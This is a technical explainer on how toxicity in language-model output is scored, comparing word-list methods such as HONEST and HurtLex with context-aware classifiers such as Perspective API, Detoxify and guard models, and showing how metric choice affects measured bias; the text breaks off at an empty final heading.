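# Measuring toxicity in generated text: word-level and context-aware classifiers, and their effect on measured bias

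## What is being measured when generated text is scored for toxicity?

Large language models generate text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. They learn which token is likely to come next from very large collections of text, much of it from the web. Some of that text contains insults, slurs and threats, and a model trained on it can produce similar language, sometimes after an inoffensive opening. Researchers call such output toxic. To measure how much of it a model produces, they give the model the start of a text (the prompt), let it write more (the continuation), and score the result with a second program.

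The second program, a classifier, takes a piece of text and returns a score, usually between 0 and 1, that rises with the likelihood that the text is toxic. The researcher picks a threshold, most often 0.5, and counts every text above it as toxic. The classifier is meant to stand in for the judgement of human raters, because one evaluation can involve millions of short texts and reading abuse for hours is hard on people. Nearly every published toxicity rate is therefore a result for one language model scored by one classifier, and changing either can change the rate.

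For most of the field's history, the classifier was Perspective API, a free scoring service that Google's Jigsaw unit launched in 2017 and will close on 31 December 2026. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 241 papers that use or study it, including 61 that use it to evaluate language models.

### What the score stands for

Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to drive someone out of a discussion. Most research on language models has adopted that wording. The classifier learned a slightly broader definition. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the published definition requires both rudeness and the effect on readers, while the people who labelled the training comments were told that either was enough.

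Definitions of toxicity differ between instruments, so two studies that both report "toxicity" can be measuring different things. *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026), for example, uses a language model to score text from 1 to 5, with a definition that includes overtly sexual content and biased statements about protected groups.

A Perspective score measures how certain the classifier is that a text is toxic, not how severe the toxicity is. As Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) explain in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, a text that scores 0.7 is not necessarily nastier than one that scores 0.5. Researchers disagree about how literally to take that certainty. *REALTOXICITYPROMPTS* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020), which set the standard procedure, treats the score as a probability because Jigsaw had calibrated it, meaning adjusted it so that scores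 match observed frequencies. Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw calibrated it on a set in which half the texts were toxic, unlike any real collection.

The objection is a serious one. If a score of 0.7 is exactly right for the balanced set, seven in ten texts with that score are toxic. In a collection where only 5% of texts are toxic, and where the classifier otherwise behaves the same, that share falls to about 11%. The scores still rank texts in the same order, but 0.5 no longer marks the point above which a text is more likely toxic than not, so the threshold is better understood as a convention.

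### The RealToxicityPrompts procedure

Gehman and colleagues began with a large public collection of English web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They split the pages into sentences, scored each sentence with Perspective API, and drew 25,000 from each quarter of the scale, 100,000 in all. Toxic sentences are rare online, so a random sample would have contained very few. They then cut every sentence in half and used the first half, about twelve words on average, as the prompt.

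RealToxicityPrompts also scored the two halves of each sentence, the prompt and its continuation, separately, which gave roughly 22,000 toxic prompts and 77,000 non-toxic ones. Usually only one half of a toxic sentence was toxic, so many sentences that scored high overall had harmless-looking prompts. These prompts test whether a model produces toxic text without provocation.

The model under test receives each prompt and writes 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens. The continuations differ because the model picks each token at random from the more likely candidates. Perspective API then scores each continuation without the prompt, and the researchers report results for toxic and non-toxic prompts separately. The full set of prompts produces about 2.5 million scores per model.

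To check Perspective's scores, three of the researchers judged 100 texts from GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019. Their verdicts matched Perspective's 80% of the time, compared with 88% for 100 human-written web documents. A sample of 100 is small, but one would expect a classifier built for reader comments to do worse on machine-written fragments.

Welbl and colleagues found that 20-token continuations can be too short to judge, and that a hard stop can cut a word in two. A continuation that stops partway through a longer, innocent word may end in "ass", and the classifier reacts to that. Agreement between the automatic scores and human ratings tended to rise with longer continuations.

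Later studies have used the same prompts but changed nearly everything else. *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* (2026) scores 20-token continuations with Detoxify, an open-source classifier trained on data that Jigsaw published, and reports the average score. *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026) generates only 10 tokens. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), which introduced the HELM benchmark suite, samples five continuations for each of 1,000 prompts.

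### Three ways to sum up the same scores

To compare models, researchers combine the scores of each model's continuations into a single number, commonly in one of three ways. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) presents all three. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among each prompt's continuations, averaged over all prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one continuation that passes the threshold. Toxic fraction is the share of all continuations that pass it.

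An invented example with two prompts and four continuations each shows how far apart they can lie.

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Highest | Above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 of 4 |
| Prompt B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0 of 4 |

Expected maximum toxicity is (0.90 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.65. Toxicity probability is 1/2 = 0.50, since one of the two prompts produced a toxic continuation. Toxic fraction is 1/8 = 0.125, since one of the eight texts is toxic. Using the same texts and the same classifier, one could therefore report that the model is toxic half the time or an eighth of the time, depending on the metric.

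The three metrics also respond to different changes. If all four continuations of prompt A scored 0.90, the model would be plainly worse and toxic fraction would rise to 4/8 = 0.50, but expected maximum toxicity and toxicity probability would not change. *ToViLaG* (2023) criticizes both metrics for ignoring how many of the samples are toxic. If instead the original 0.90 score dropped to 0.55, expected maximum toxicity would fall to 0.475, while toxicity probability and toxic fraction would stay the same because 0.55 is still above the threshold. Since the score expresses certainty, the "worst" continuation is the one the classifier is most certain is toxic, which may not be the one a reader would find most offensive.

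Published figures for GPT-2 show a similar gap. On non-toxic prompts, Gehman and colleagues measured an expected maximum toxicity of 0.51 and a toxicity probability of 0.48. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026), a replication, found that 4.2% of GPT-2's continuations scored above 0.5. The set-ups and scoring dates differ, so this is not a controlled comparison, but the results are compatible because 48% is a share of prompts and 4.2% is a share of continuations. *Aya Model* (2024) notes that expected maximum toxicity and toxicity probability both rise when researchers draw more samples per prompt.

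A metric's name does not reliably show which number a paper reports. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) describes toxicity probability as the average score over many outputs, expressed as a percentage. In the invented table that would be 26%, not 50%. But this description cannot fit the paper's own results. For Mistral 7B, an open model, on toxic prompts, it gives an expected maximum toxicity of 0.86 and a toxicity probability of 99.5%, and an average of scores can never exceed the average of their maxima. The paper appears to report the usual metric but describe it incorrectly. The threshold can also be ambiguous. Pozzobon and colleagues noticed that the 2020 paper counts a score of exactly 0.5 as toxic, while its code does not. This difference has little effect on the totals, but it can stop two groups from reproducing each other's numbers.

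### From toxicity to measured bias

Researchers can also use these scores to compare social groups. They write or collect prompts that mention different groups, let the model continue them, and compute a summary for each group. *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models* (2022) does this for gender, race and religion, using expected maximum toxicity and toxicity probability. A simpler method is to compare mean scores by their ratio and difference. If continuations about group A average 0.12 and those about group B average 0.08, the ratio is 1.5 and the difference is 0.04. Both are useful because the same difference can correspond to different ratios. Means of 0.62 and 0.58 also differ by 0.04, but their ratio is only about 1.07.

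"Bias" in this sense is narrower than in some of the literature. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* defines social bias as a systematic asymmetry in language choice and measures it by counting words, for instance how often male and female terms appear near the names of occupations. A toxicity ratio captures only the asymmetry that the classifier detects, and it also includes the classifier's errors. Suppose the model writes about both groups in the same way and the true mean toxicity is 0.08 for each, but the classifier adds 0.04 to the score of any text that names group A. The measured ratio is again 1.5, so the ratio alone cannot distinguish classifier error from a real difference in the model's text.

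### What the classifier reads and what it scores

Everything so far took the continuation as the classifier's input. That was a choice, and there are four main options.

The narrowest input to a toxicity scorer is a single word. A list of offensive terms, for instance, treats each entry the same way wherever it appears. Other scorers take the continuation alone, as in the RealToxicityPrompts procedure, or the prompt and continuation together. In *QuEst* (2025), for example, a language model acting as judge receives both, with an instruction to rate the response, and the researchers compute a score from the probabilities it assigns to two possible answers, such as "safe" and "unsafe". The widest input is the conversation, meaning earlier messages or the article under discussion. Rieder and Skop wrote in *The fabrics of machine moderation* (2021) that systems using this context were still rare.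 Google's reference documentation for Perspective API lists a field for an article or a previous comment, but Hartmann and colleagues describe the service as scoring isolated text. HELM's designers scored continuations alone, but conceded that toxicity is better assessed with more context.

A classifier can score individual words while using the whole sentence as input. A word list has one entry for "killed" and applies it equally to "The band killed it last night" and to a crime report. A neural model can process the whole sentence before scoring each token, so it may give "killed" a lower score in the sentence about the band than in the crime report. Although both methods give each word a score, only the list is a word-level classifier, because the model's per-token scores reflect the context.

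The text examined and the text scored can also differ in other ways. A program may check words one by one and label the whole text as soon as it finds a match. A judge may read the prompt but score only the response. Welbl and colleagues similarly showed human raters both parts and asked whether the continuation added to the toxicity already present. Joining the prompt and continuation and scoring them as one text is a different measurement, because an offensive prompt can then raise the score of a polite reply. Perspective API returns scores for spans within a text as well as for the whole text, and according to Pozzobon and colleagues, HELM used a span score where the original procedure had used the whole-text score.

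In this invented exchange, the toxicity verdict depends on which text is scored. A forum moderator asks a chatbot for an example of a comment that the rules forbid. The chatbot's answer begins "People who support the other team", which serves as the prompt, and the continuation is "belong in the trash." The verdicts below are what a careful reader would conclude from each input, not measured scores.

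Few lists of slurs and swearwords include "trash", so a word-by-word check would probably flag nothing. The continuation alone looks harmless because it could be about household waste. Read together with the prompt, it is an insult that most readers would call toxic. Many of those readers would change their minds if they also saw the moderator's question, which shows that the insult was a requested example.

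If "Greasy pizza boxes" replaces the prompt about rival supporters, the third verdict changes to harmless. The first two cannot change, because neither input contains the prompt. A classifier that reads only the continuation must give both versions the same score, however good it is.

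## How do word-level classifiers work, and what can they not see?

A program that uses a word list needs a rule for combining matches. It can flag the text at the first match, count the matches, or add up their weights. Many lists treat every entry alike, but some grade them. *An Italian lexical resource for incivility detection*, for example, gives each headword an offensiveness score.

### HONEST, step by step

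*HONEST* (Nozza, Bianchi and Hovy, 2021) uses a word list to measure how often a language model finishes a neutral sentence about a woman or a man with a hurtful word. It combines 15 unfinished sentences, such as "The woman dreams of being a ___", with 28 terms for people, half female and half male, to make 420 templates in each of six languages: English, Italian, French, Portuguese, Romanian and Spanish.

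The model fills each template with its K most likely completions, where K is 1, 5 or 20. A program then looks up each completion in HurtLex, a multilingual list of hurtful words. The score is the share of completions that it finds there:

HONEST = Σₜ Σ꜀ 1[c is in HurtLex] / (|T| × K)

Here T is the set of templates, the sums run over every template t and each of its K completions c, and the bracket equals 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. BERT-base, an English model from Google that predicts blanked-out words, produces 420 completions with K = 1, and its published score of 1.19% corresponds to 5 matches. With K = 20, it produces 8,400 completions, and its score of 3.55% corresponds to 298 matches. Across all models, Nozza and colleagues report a hurtful completion 4.3% of the time.

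The formula gives a model's twentieth guess as much weight as its first, so the choice of K can reverse a comparison. One version of the French model CamemBERT scored 18.57% at K = 1, about twice ItalianBERT XXL's 9.05%. At K = 20, the French model scored lower, 7.07% against 9.12%. A low K is closer to what a user would see.

Completion length also affects the score. BERT fills the blank with a single token, while GPT-2 continues the sentence with several words, and its completion counts as hurtful if any of them is in the list. English GPT-2 scored 13.0% at K = 20, well above BERT-base, and Nozza and colleagues attribute the generally higher GPT-2 scores to this difference in set-up. For example, if each word had an independent 1% chance of matching, a one-word completion would match 1% of the time and a twenty-word completion 18% of the time. HONEST scores are therefore hard to compare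 between models that write different amounts of text.

### What is in the list, and what is missing

HurtLex began as an Italian list of more than 1,000 words that the linguist Tullio De Mauro compiled for a parliamentary committee on intolerance. Bassignana, Basile and Patti (*Hurtlex*, 2018) kept its 17 categories, which include slurs, derogatory words, animals, plants, occupations and crimes, and translated the list into 53 languages with BabelNet, a multilingual dictionary and encyclopedia.

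Most words have several senses, and translating all of them would have filled the list with irrelevant entries, so annotators sorted the senses first. The Italian word "finocchio", for example, is the name of a metro station in Rome, the word for fennel, and an offensive term for a gay man. The station was easy to discard, but fennel was harder to classify because the insult may derive from it. When two experts applied the final, finer set of labels, they agreed on only 61% of items. The project released a conservative version containing only translations of offensive senses, and an inclusive one that adds metaphors and words with negative connotations.

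Sorting the senses improves the translations, but the lookup still matches a word regardless of its sense. The finished list contains "finocchio", which is Italian for fennel and also a homophobic slur, so a salad recipe containing the word will match.

Researchers who checked the translated lists by hand found many errors. In *Measuring Gender Bias in West Slavic Language Models* (Martinková, Stańczak and Augenstein, 2023), a native speaker read the Czech list and recognized only 2,231 of its 3,015 entries as correct Czech words. In *On a Hurtlex resource for Bulgarian*, Osenova (2024) cut the Bulgarian list from 2,865 entries to 1,370 in an initial clean-up, which removed errors such as "apple parquet" and "with the exception of" and merged different forms of the same word. She had so far marked 817 of the remaining entries as clearly offensive.

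Some valid entries in a word list are not insults. Martinková and colleagues found that Czech and Slovak models scored higher for toxicity on sentences about men than about women, and traced this to completions about violence, death and illness. A sentence about a man dying can be grim without being toxic in the sense of driving someone out of a discussion.

Missing words cause the opposite error. The Italian list has the masculine forms of several insults, such as "cretino", but not the feminine "cretina", so it undercounts some insults aimed at women. Larger gaps may have affected the 2025 extension of HONEST to Arabic and German. Elsafoury and Hartmann (2025), in *Out of Sight Out of Mind*, wrote roughly 28,000 unfinished sentences naming marginalized and dominant groups in 25 countries, and had nine models continue them by up to 20 tokens. The table gives the size of each HurtLex list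 and the mean HONEST scores, in percent, for the four models that had results in every language and answered reliably enough to compare.

| | Standard Arabic | Egyptian Arabic | German | English (UK) | English (US) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom-7b1 | 11.2 | 11.8 | 1.4 | 27 | 27 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.3 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 25.4 | 24.2 |
| Aya 8B | 5.56 | 6.78 | 3.4 | 23.7 | 24.1 |
| GPT-4 | 0.2 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
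| HurtLex entries | 1,147 | 1,147 | 2,043 | 3,360 | 3,360 |

Llama's hurtfulness score in the table is about eight times as high in British English as in German, but Elsafoury and Hartmann doubt that its completions differ that much. They found that the Arabic and German lists lack many insults specific to those languages and contain some English ones instead, so hurtful completions could go undetected. They also saw more completions unrelated to the prompt in Arabic and German, which separately lowers the scores.

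Both explanations are plausible, but separating them would require rescoring the same completions with a fuller list, which the study did not do. The number of entries cannot fully explain the differences in score, because Bloom, Llama and Aya all scored lower in German than in Arabic, even though the German list is nearly twice as long. Elsafoury and Hartmann also cite the original HONEST results as showing that English GPT-2 scored well above its Italian, French and Portuguese counterparts. The original table does not support this, since the French model scored highest at K = 20, with 17.8% compared with 13.0% for English.

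Off-topic output had an even clearer effect in Scandinavian models. In *Measuring Harmful Representations in Scandinavian Language Models*, Touileb and Nozza (2022) tested nine Danish, Norwegian and Swedish models with both HurtLex and Perspective API, one of the few direct comparisons between a word list and a classifier that reads the sentence. They machine-translated the completed sentences into English for Perspective. At K = 20, the HurtLex-based HONEST score was 3.36% for DanishBERT and 0.12% for DanishRoBERTa, a 28-fold difference. Perspective flagged 3.97% and 2.34% of their sentences, less than a twofold difference.

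DanishRoBERTa failed the task, mostly returning nonsense such as punctuation marks. These match nothing in HurtLex, so its HONEST score was nearly perfect. Perspective scored the whole sentence, so some of its flags may be due to the template and others to the translation. The two methods also gave different results for the gap between sentences about women and sentences about men.

### Why fixed word weights cannot represent meaning

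Better translation and more entries would fix many of these errors, but even a perfect list would produce the ones that come from giving each word a fixed weight.

A word-level classifier gives each word w a weight v(w), combines the weights into a score for the text x, and compares that score with a threshold θ. One common scorer adds the weights, S(x) = v(w₁) + … + v(wₙ). Another takes the largest, M(x) = max v(wᵢ). Flagging any text that contains a word from a list is the same as using the second scorer with weights of 1 for listed words and 0 for all others. HONEST applies this any-match rule to GPT-2's longer completions.

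Compare two sentences:

- "You are smart, not stupid."
- "You are stupid, not smart."

The two sentences contain the same five words. A classifier that scores a sentence by the sum or maximum of its word weights ignores word order, so it must give both the same score, whatever the weights. Only one of the sentences is an insult, so the classifier must misclassify one of them.

One might try to handle negation by giving "not" a negative weight, so that it cancels "stupid". But "not" can also create an insult. A good classifier should flag "You are stupid" and "You are not smart", and pass "You are smart" and "You are not stupid". The two insults together contain exactly the same words as the two harmless sentences together, so

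S(You are stupid) + S(You are not smart) = S(You are smart) + S(You are not stupid).

If both insults score above θ, the left side is greater than 2θ. If both harmless sentences score at or below θ, the right side is at most 2θ. The two sides are equal, so no choice of weights can classify all four sentences correctly. Dividing by the number of words does not help, because the weight of "not" would have to be below θ for "You are not stupid" to pass and above θ for "You are not smart" to be flagged. Using the highest word weight as the score is even worse, because adding a word can never lower it, so "You are not stupid" always scores at least as high as "You are stupid".

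The same argument applies to harmless words that insult in combination. "Wet blanket" (someone who spoils other people's fun) and "couch potato" (a lazy person) are mild insults. Swapping their second words gives "wet potato" and "couch blanket", which are not insults. Both pairs use the same four words, so a classifier that adds word scores cannot flag both insults and pass both harmless phrases. A classifier that takes the highest word score can flag "wet blanket" only if "wet" or "blanket" is above the threshold alone, and then it also flags harmless uses of that word, as in weather reports or descriptions of bedding. In Osenova's Bulgarian example, the expression for "strange bird" can offend when said of a person, although the word for "bird" is inoffensive.

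A classifier that adds up word weights can sometimes flag a specific combination of words. If "strange" and "bird" each have a weight of 0.3, "strange bird" passes a threshold of 0.5, but neither word does alone. However, the classifier also wrongly flags ordinary sentences that contain "strange" and another word with a weight of 0.3.

Quotation causes a similar problem. "He apologised for calling her an idiot" reports an insult and an apology for it, but a classifier that takes the maximum word score rates it at least as high as "idiot" alone. If the classifier adds the word scores instead, negative weights for "apologised" and "calling" could bring the total below the threshold, but they would also lower the score of "The idiot apologised for calling so late", where the speaker is making the insult.

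The usual fix is to list phrases as well as words, and HurtLex already includes some phrases. An entry for "wet blanket" covers that idiom, and an entry for "not stupid" covers that negation, but "not at all stupid" needs a separate entry. Each addition lets the scorer use a little more context, but someone has to anticipate every phrase.

Phrase lists can't identify some insults either. Osenova notes that "You are very smart!" can be sarcastic. The sincere and sarcastic versions are worded identically, so even a classifier that uses the whole sentence would need information about the situation to tell them apart.

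The proof shows that errors are unavoidable but not how common they are. If nearly every listed word in a model's output is a direct insult, a word list can give a reasonable total even if it misclassifies particular sentences. The list does worse on text full of quotations, denials and discussion of abuse.

### What word lists do well

Researchers still use word lists. *FairLangProc* (Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo, 2025) includes HONEST in a software package for measuring and reducing bias. Word lists are practical because a program can score all 8,400 completions for one model in a moment, without special hardware or an outside service.

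Lists are also transparent, because each flag traces back to one entry that a reader can check and dispute. People found the errors in the Czech and Bulgarian lists because they could read the lists through. This is harder with longer lists. Martinková and colleagues also used an emotion lexicon of more than 19,000 words, which they considered too large for native speakers to check.

Finally, a word list gives repeatable results, because the same version and matching rule will give the same result on the same text next year. A hosted classifier can be retrained without notice, and once Perspective API closes, nobody will be able to repeat its measurements through the public service. A saved copy of HurtLex will still work. But researchers must report which list they used for others to repeat their measurements. The HONEST function in *FairLangProc* accepts any list the user supplies, and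 the example in its documentation uses six English insults. Scores from that list and from the full HurtLex would both be called HONEST scores, but they would be barely comparable.

These strengths make a list useful as a fixed reference alongside a classifier that reads context. If the two give different results, a researcher can look up which words produced the matches. A low score from the list alone is weaker evidence, since the text may be polite, insult people in words the list lacks, or consist only of punctuation.

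### Scoring each token in context

A neural model can score each token in context instead of giving each word a fixed weight. Training such a model is difficult because people usually label whole comments as toxic or not, and labelling every token would take much longer.

**Multiple-instance learning** is a way to learn token scores from labels on whole texts. It treats a text as a bag of tokens and assumes that a toxic text contains at least one toxic token, while a harmless text contains none. The model scores every token, combines the scores into one for the text, and compares the result with the human label. If the two differ, training adjusts the token scores. Suppose people have labelled "you total clown" toxic. The words "you" and "total" also occur in thousands of harmless comments, so training lowers their scores and "clown" ends up with the highest toxicity score of the three.

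MIL-Decoding, which Xu Zhang and Xiaojun Wan published in 2023, uses a scorer of this type to detoxify a language model's text as the model generates it. The scorer estimates the toxicity of possible next tokens given the text so far, and the method makes the toxic ones less likely. The score for "blanket" can therefore depend on the word "wet" before it, but not on the words that would come after it.

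The bag assumption, that a toxic text contains at least one toxic token, is also a simplification. In a sarcastic "You are very smart!", no token is toxic. If the text is labeled toxic, training must still raise the score of some token, and that score is better understood as a way to account for the text's label than as a measure of the word's own toxicity.

**Toxic-span detection** looks for the exact stretch of text that makes a comment toxic. A model can learn to do this from enough examples in which people have marked those stretches. Another approach finds them using a classifier that only scores whole sentences. Wang, Sudhakar and Ji (2021), in *Simple Text Detoxification by Identifying a Linear Toxic Subspace in Language Model Embeddings*, blanked out each token of a toxic sentence in turn, rescoring the sentence each time. They kept the blank that lowered the toxicity score most,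 then repeated this until the score fell below 0.25.

In "another stupid hateful story by a clueless writer", the procedure blanked "stupid" and "hateful" but left "clueless". The search stops as soon as the sentence as a whole falls below the threshold, so it may leave some insults in place, and the fact that "clueless" remained does not mean the classifier would rate it as polite. The procedure is also slower than a lookup. Counting each word as one token, it ran the classifier 8 + 7 = 15 times to choose those two blanks.

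The classifier uses the words on both sides of each blank, so this method can use context that MIL-Decoding lacks. But that context is limited to one sentence, and the classifier's mistakes carry over to the method. Wang and colleagues chose a classifier trained on rebalanced data because an ordinary one might have blanked out the names of social groups.

### Guard models that judge a response as it is written

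Streaming guard models score each token of a chatbot's response as another model generates it, so that the system can stop the response before the user sees the rest. Most detect "unsafe" content, which also includes material such as instructions for violence or crime, so their results are not toxicity rates.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes two versions of a guard model from Alibaba's Qwen team. The generative version reads a finished response. The streaming version first rates the user's prompt and then labels each token of the response safe, unsafe or controversial. According to *SalamahBench* (2026), each label depends on that token and all the tokens before it.

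The developers had labels for whole responses and needed labels for tokens. They cut off each unsafe response after each token in turn, and several language models continued each fragment in different ways. A fragment failed the first test if the generative guard judged at least 85% of its continuations unsafe or controversial. This test alone would flag too many harmless tokens, because language models sometimes turn a harmless opening into something harmful. A large language model therefore also judged each fragment by itself, without considering what might come next. The first token whose fragment failed both tests marked the point where the response became unsafe, and every token from there on received the label of the whole response.

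Under this scheme, even "the" is labeled unsafe if it comes after that point. No word list could produce such labels, because each label describes the response so far, not the word itself.

The report compares the versions by F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that falls with both missed cases and false alarms. On English responses, the small, medium and large streaming guards averaged 79.2, 81.8 and 81.1, while the generative ones averaged 82.0, 83.7 and 83.9. The gap narrowed to between 0.2 and 1.8 points on user prompts, which both versions see in full. A smaller gap is expected there if missing context causes part of the loss, but the two versions also differ in design, so the comparison does not isolate that effect. The averages somewhat overstate the performance of both versions, because for each test set the report uses whichever treatment of "controversial" cases scored better.

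Evaluators need another rule to turn many token labels into one verdict. *NExT-Guard* (2026), which compares Qwen3Guard with the streaming guards SCM and Kelp, counts a response as unsafe if the guard triggers at any point. Under this rule, longer texts have more chances to fail, as with GPT-2's longer completions in HONEST. If a guard wrongly flagged one harmless token in a thousand, independently each time, it would flag about 26% of harmless 300-token responses. Qwen's developers reduce the problem by requiring two consecutive flagged tokens. This helps less than it would if errors were independent, because errors on neighbouring tokens tend to occur together.

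No such rule can account for words that have not been written yet. For example, a response might begin, "People from that town are all thieves", and continue, "was the pamphlet's first line, and it was a lie." At "thieves", the guard's input contains only the slander. By the final token it also contains the correction, but a rule that counts any earlier trigger ignores the guard's output at that point. The system could hold back a sentence or two before showing them, which would give the guard more context but make the user wait.

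## How do context-aware classifiers work, and how much context do they use?

Context-aware classifiers such as Perspective API and Detoxify score a text once it is complete, so they can take every word into account. They convert the words to numbers, adjust each word's numbers based on the other words, and combine the results into one score. The score doesn't depend on who wrote the text or what message it answers unless that information is included in the input.

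### From text to score

The Perspective model used for the original RealToxicityPrompts results was a convolutional neural network. According to Gehman and colleagues, Jigsaw trained it on a private collection of comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites. A typical network of this kind replaces each word with a vector, a list of numbers learned in training. It slides filters along the text, each covering a few neighbouring words, and keeps each filter's strongest response. A final layer adds up these responses, giving some more weight than others, and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1.

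Unlike a word list, a filter can respond strongly to "are stupid" and weakly to "not stupid", because it covers both words at once and is sensitive to their order. But a filter that spans four words cannot connect an insult with an apology ten words earlier. The final layer receives the filter's responses to both phrases, with little information about how the phrases relate.

In *A New Generation of Perspective API*, Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022) describe a successor called a Charformer, which starts from bytes instead of words. In English text, each letter is one byte. At every position, the network considers blocks of one, two, three and four bytes, merges the vectors in each block into one, and gives each block a score s. It then converts the four scores into weights that add up to 1:

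P(b) = exp(s(b)) / [exp(s(1)) + exp(s(2)) + exp(s(3)) + exp(s(4))]

The network mixes the four block vectors in these proportions. For example, scores of 0, 0, 1 and 2 would give the four-byte block 61% of the weight and the three-byte block 22%. The model learns its own word pieces during training instead of using a fixed vocabulary, which helps with disguised spellings such as "st*pid".

A transformer, the type of network that most language models use, then processes the sequence. In each layer, every position can draw information from every other position, so words at opposite ends of a comment can affect each other. The network computes the score from the final vector at a marker in front of the text.

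Jigsaw trained the Charformer in two stages. The model first learned to fill in missing stretches of text in web pages and in about 4.6 billion comments and messages. It then learned to predict toxicity from 38 million human-labeled records, in which English was the most common language.

Lees and colleagues compare models by AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen toxic comment higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. On English comments that users had sent to Perspective, the older model and the Charformer ranked comments almost equally well, with AUCs of 0.974 and 0.977. The improvement was much larger on comments that mixed languages, from 0.716 to 0.902, partly because the older service did not support all of those languages.

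Detoxify, from the content-moderation company Unitary, contains three transformers, each trained on data from a different public Jigsaw competition. According to the model card for one of them, *unbiased-toxic-roberta*, up to ten people rated each comment as very toxic, toxic, hard to say or not toxic. In the first competition, which used Wikipedia comments, a comment has a label of 1 if most annotators chose toxic and 0 otherwise, according to TensorFlow's dataset documentation. A comment that six out of ten people found toxic therefore has the same training label as one that all ten found toxic.

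Detoxify's models return a toxicity score and separate scores for categories such as threats and insults. According to the model card, the copies on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, give different results from the Detoxify library, so the name "Detoxify" alone does not fully identify the classifier a paper used.

Hartmann and colleagues cite a finding that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of each input, a limit missing from its published documentation.

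### Adding the conversation

The easiest way to supply context is to paste it in front of the text, for example by joining the prompt and continuation, and send both to an existing classifier without changing it. But a classifier trained on single comments has had little opportunity to learn how an earlier message changes the meaning of a reply. The short texts in RealToxicityPrompts also usually fit within the 501-character limit, but a long conversation pasted in front of a chatbot's reply could push the whole reply past it, and the score would then be based only on the conversation.

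Google's technical definition of Perspective includes a field for an article or earlier comment. It also includes an optional identifier for the community where a comment appeared, because norms differ between communities. The definition describes this identifier as a way to explore building community-specific models, and does not state that either field changes the score.

A classifier designed for conversations can process the reply separately from the conversation before it. One encoder network turns the conversation into a vector, a second does the same for the reply, and a final layer uses both vectors to score the reply. With suitable training, the classifier could give "belong in the trash" a high toxicity score after a remark about rival supporters and a low one after a remark about pizza boxes. The network learns to use the conversation only if the training labels depend on it, so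 the training examples must include conversations, and the people who labelled them must have read those conversations.

**Guard models** use one language model for all of this. Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma are language models that their developers trained further to check conversations against a written policy. The input contains the policy, the conversation with each speaker marked, and an instruction about which message to assess. Llama Guard generates the word "safe" or "unsafe" and, for an unsafe message, the categories of the policy that it violates. ShieldGemma answers a yes-or-no question about whether the text violates the policy, and its score comes from the probabilities of the two possible answers:

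score = p(Yes) / [p(Yes) + p(No)]

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.30 and "No" a probability of 0.10, with the rest spread over other words, the score is 0.75. Like a Perspective score, this number measures confidence rather than severity.

The written policy lets a researcher change the definition of toxicity without training a new model. The same reply might pass a policy against threats and fail a policy against rudeness. Hartmann and colleagues consider this an improvement over a fixed definition, but they object that whoever writes the prompt now chooses the definition, and that researchers track prompt versions no more carefully than model versions. Repeating such a measurement requires the exact policy text as well as the model.

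A general-purpose language model can do the same job with only instructions. In *TriEval*, Srikantha, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, a written rubric and had it score the responses of four language models. The whole evaluation, which also covered bias and truthfulness, cost less than two dollars. The researchers had rejected Perspective because an outside service can change between runs, but Claude Haiku runs on Anthropic's servers, so their pipeline has the same weakness.

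Claude Haiku was also one of the four models tested, so it scored its own answers. Srikantha and colleagues report clear differences in toxicity between Haiku and the three open models. These differences could partly come from how Haiku scores its own style of writing, and a second judge from another developer would have helped to check this.

### Scoring a text against two others

Protasov, Babakov and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Text Style Transfer*, tested whether a toxicity score agrees better with human ratings when it takes other texts into account. They studied programs that rewrite a toxic sentence politely while keeping its meaning, a different task from continuing a prompt. Their main dataset has about 16,600 pairs, each matching one of 100 toxic sentences in each of nine languages with a rewrite from one of 20 systems. Native speakers saw the two sentences of each pair in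 random order and chose the more toxic one, or neither.

The existing method ran a classifier on the rewrite and used the probability that it was non-toxic as the score. The new method runs the same classifier on three texts: the original, the rewrite and a polite version written by a person. A rewrite that the classifier rates as more toxic than the original gets 0. One that it rates at least as non-toxic as the human version gets 1. Between those limits, the score is meant to reflect how far the rewrite has improved on the original. These invented probabilities of being non-toxic show the effect:

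| | Original | Rewrite | Human version | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence A | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Sentence B | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0 |

The new score correlated better with the human ratings in eight of the nine languages. In English, the old score did slightly better.

This result is weaker evidence for context-aware classification than it may seem, because the classifier scores each of the three texts separately and only the scores are compared. If a harmless word that appears in all three texts inflates their scores, the comparison can cancel much of the error. This is useful, but it doesn't require the classifier to process how the texts relate. The human raters also compared texts, which gave a comparative score an advantage over one based only on the rewrite.

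Protasov and colleagues then tested language models as judges. The three-text score beat all six general-purpose judges only in Chinese. GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, did well in every language. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model that they trained on some of the human ratings had the highest correlation in five languages, including English. They trained it on the output of 14 rewriting systems and tested it on the other six. Since all the systems rewrote the same sentences, the test does not measure how well the judge handles new sentences.

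### Reading context and using it

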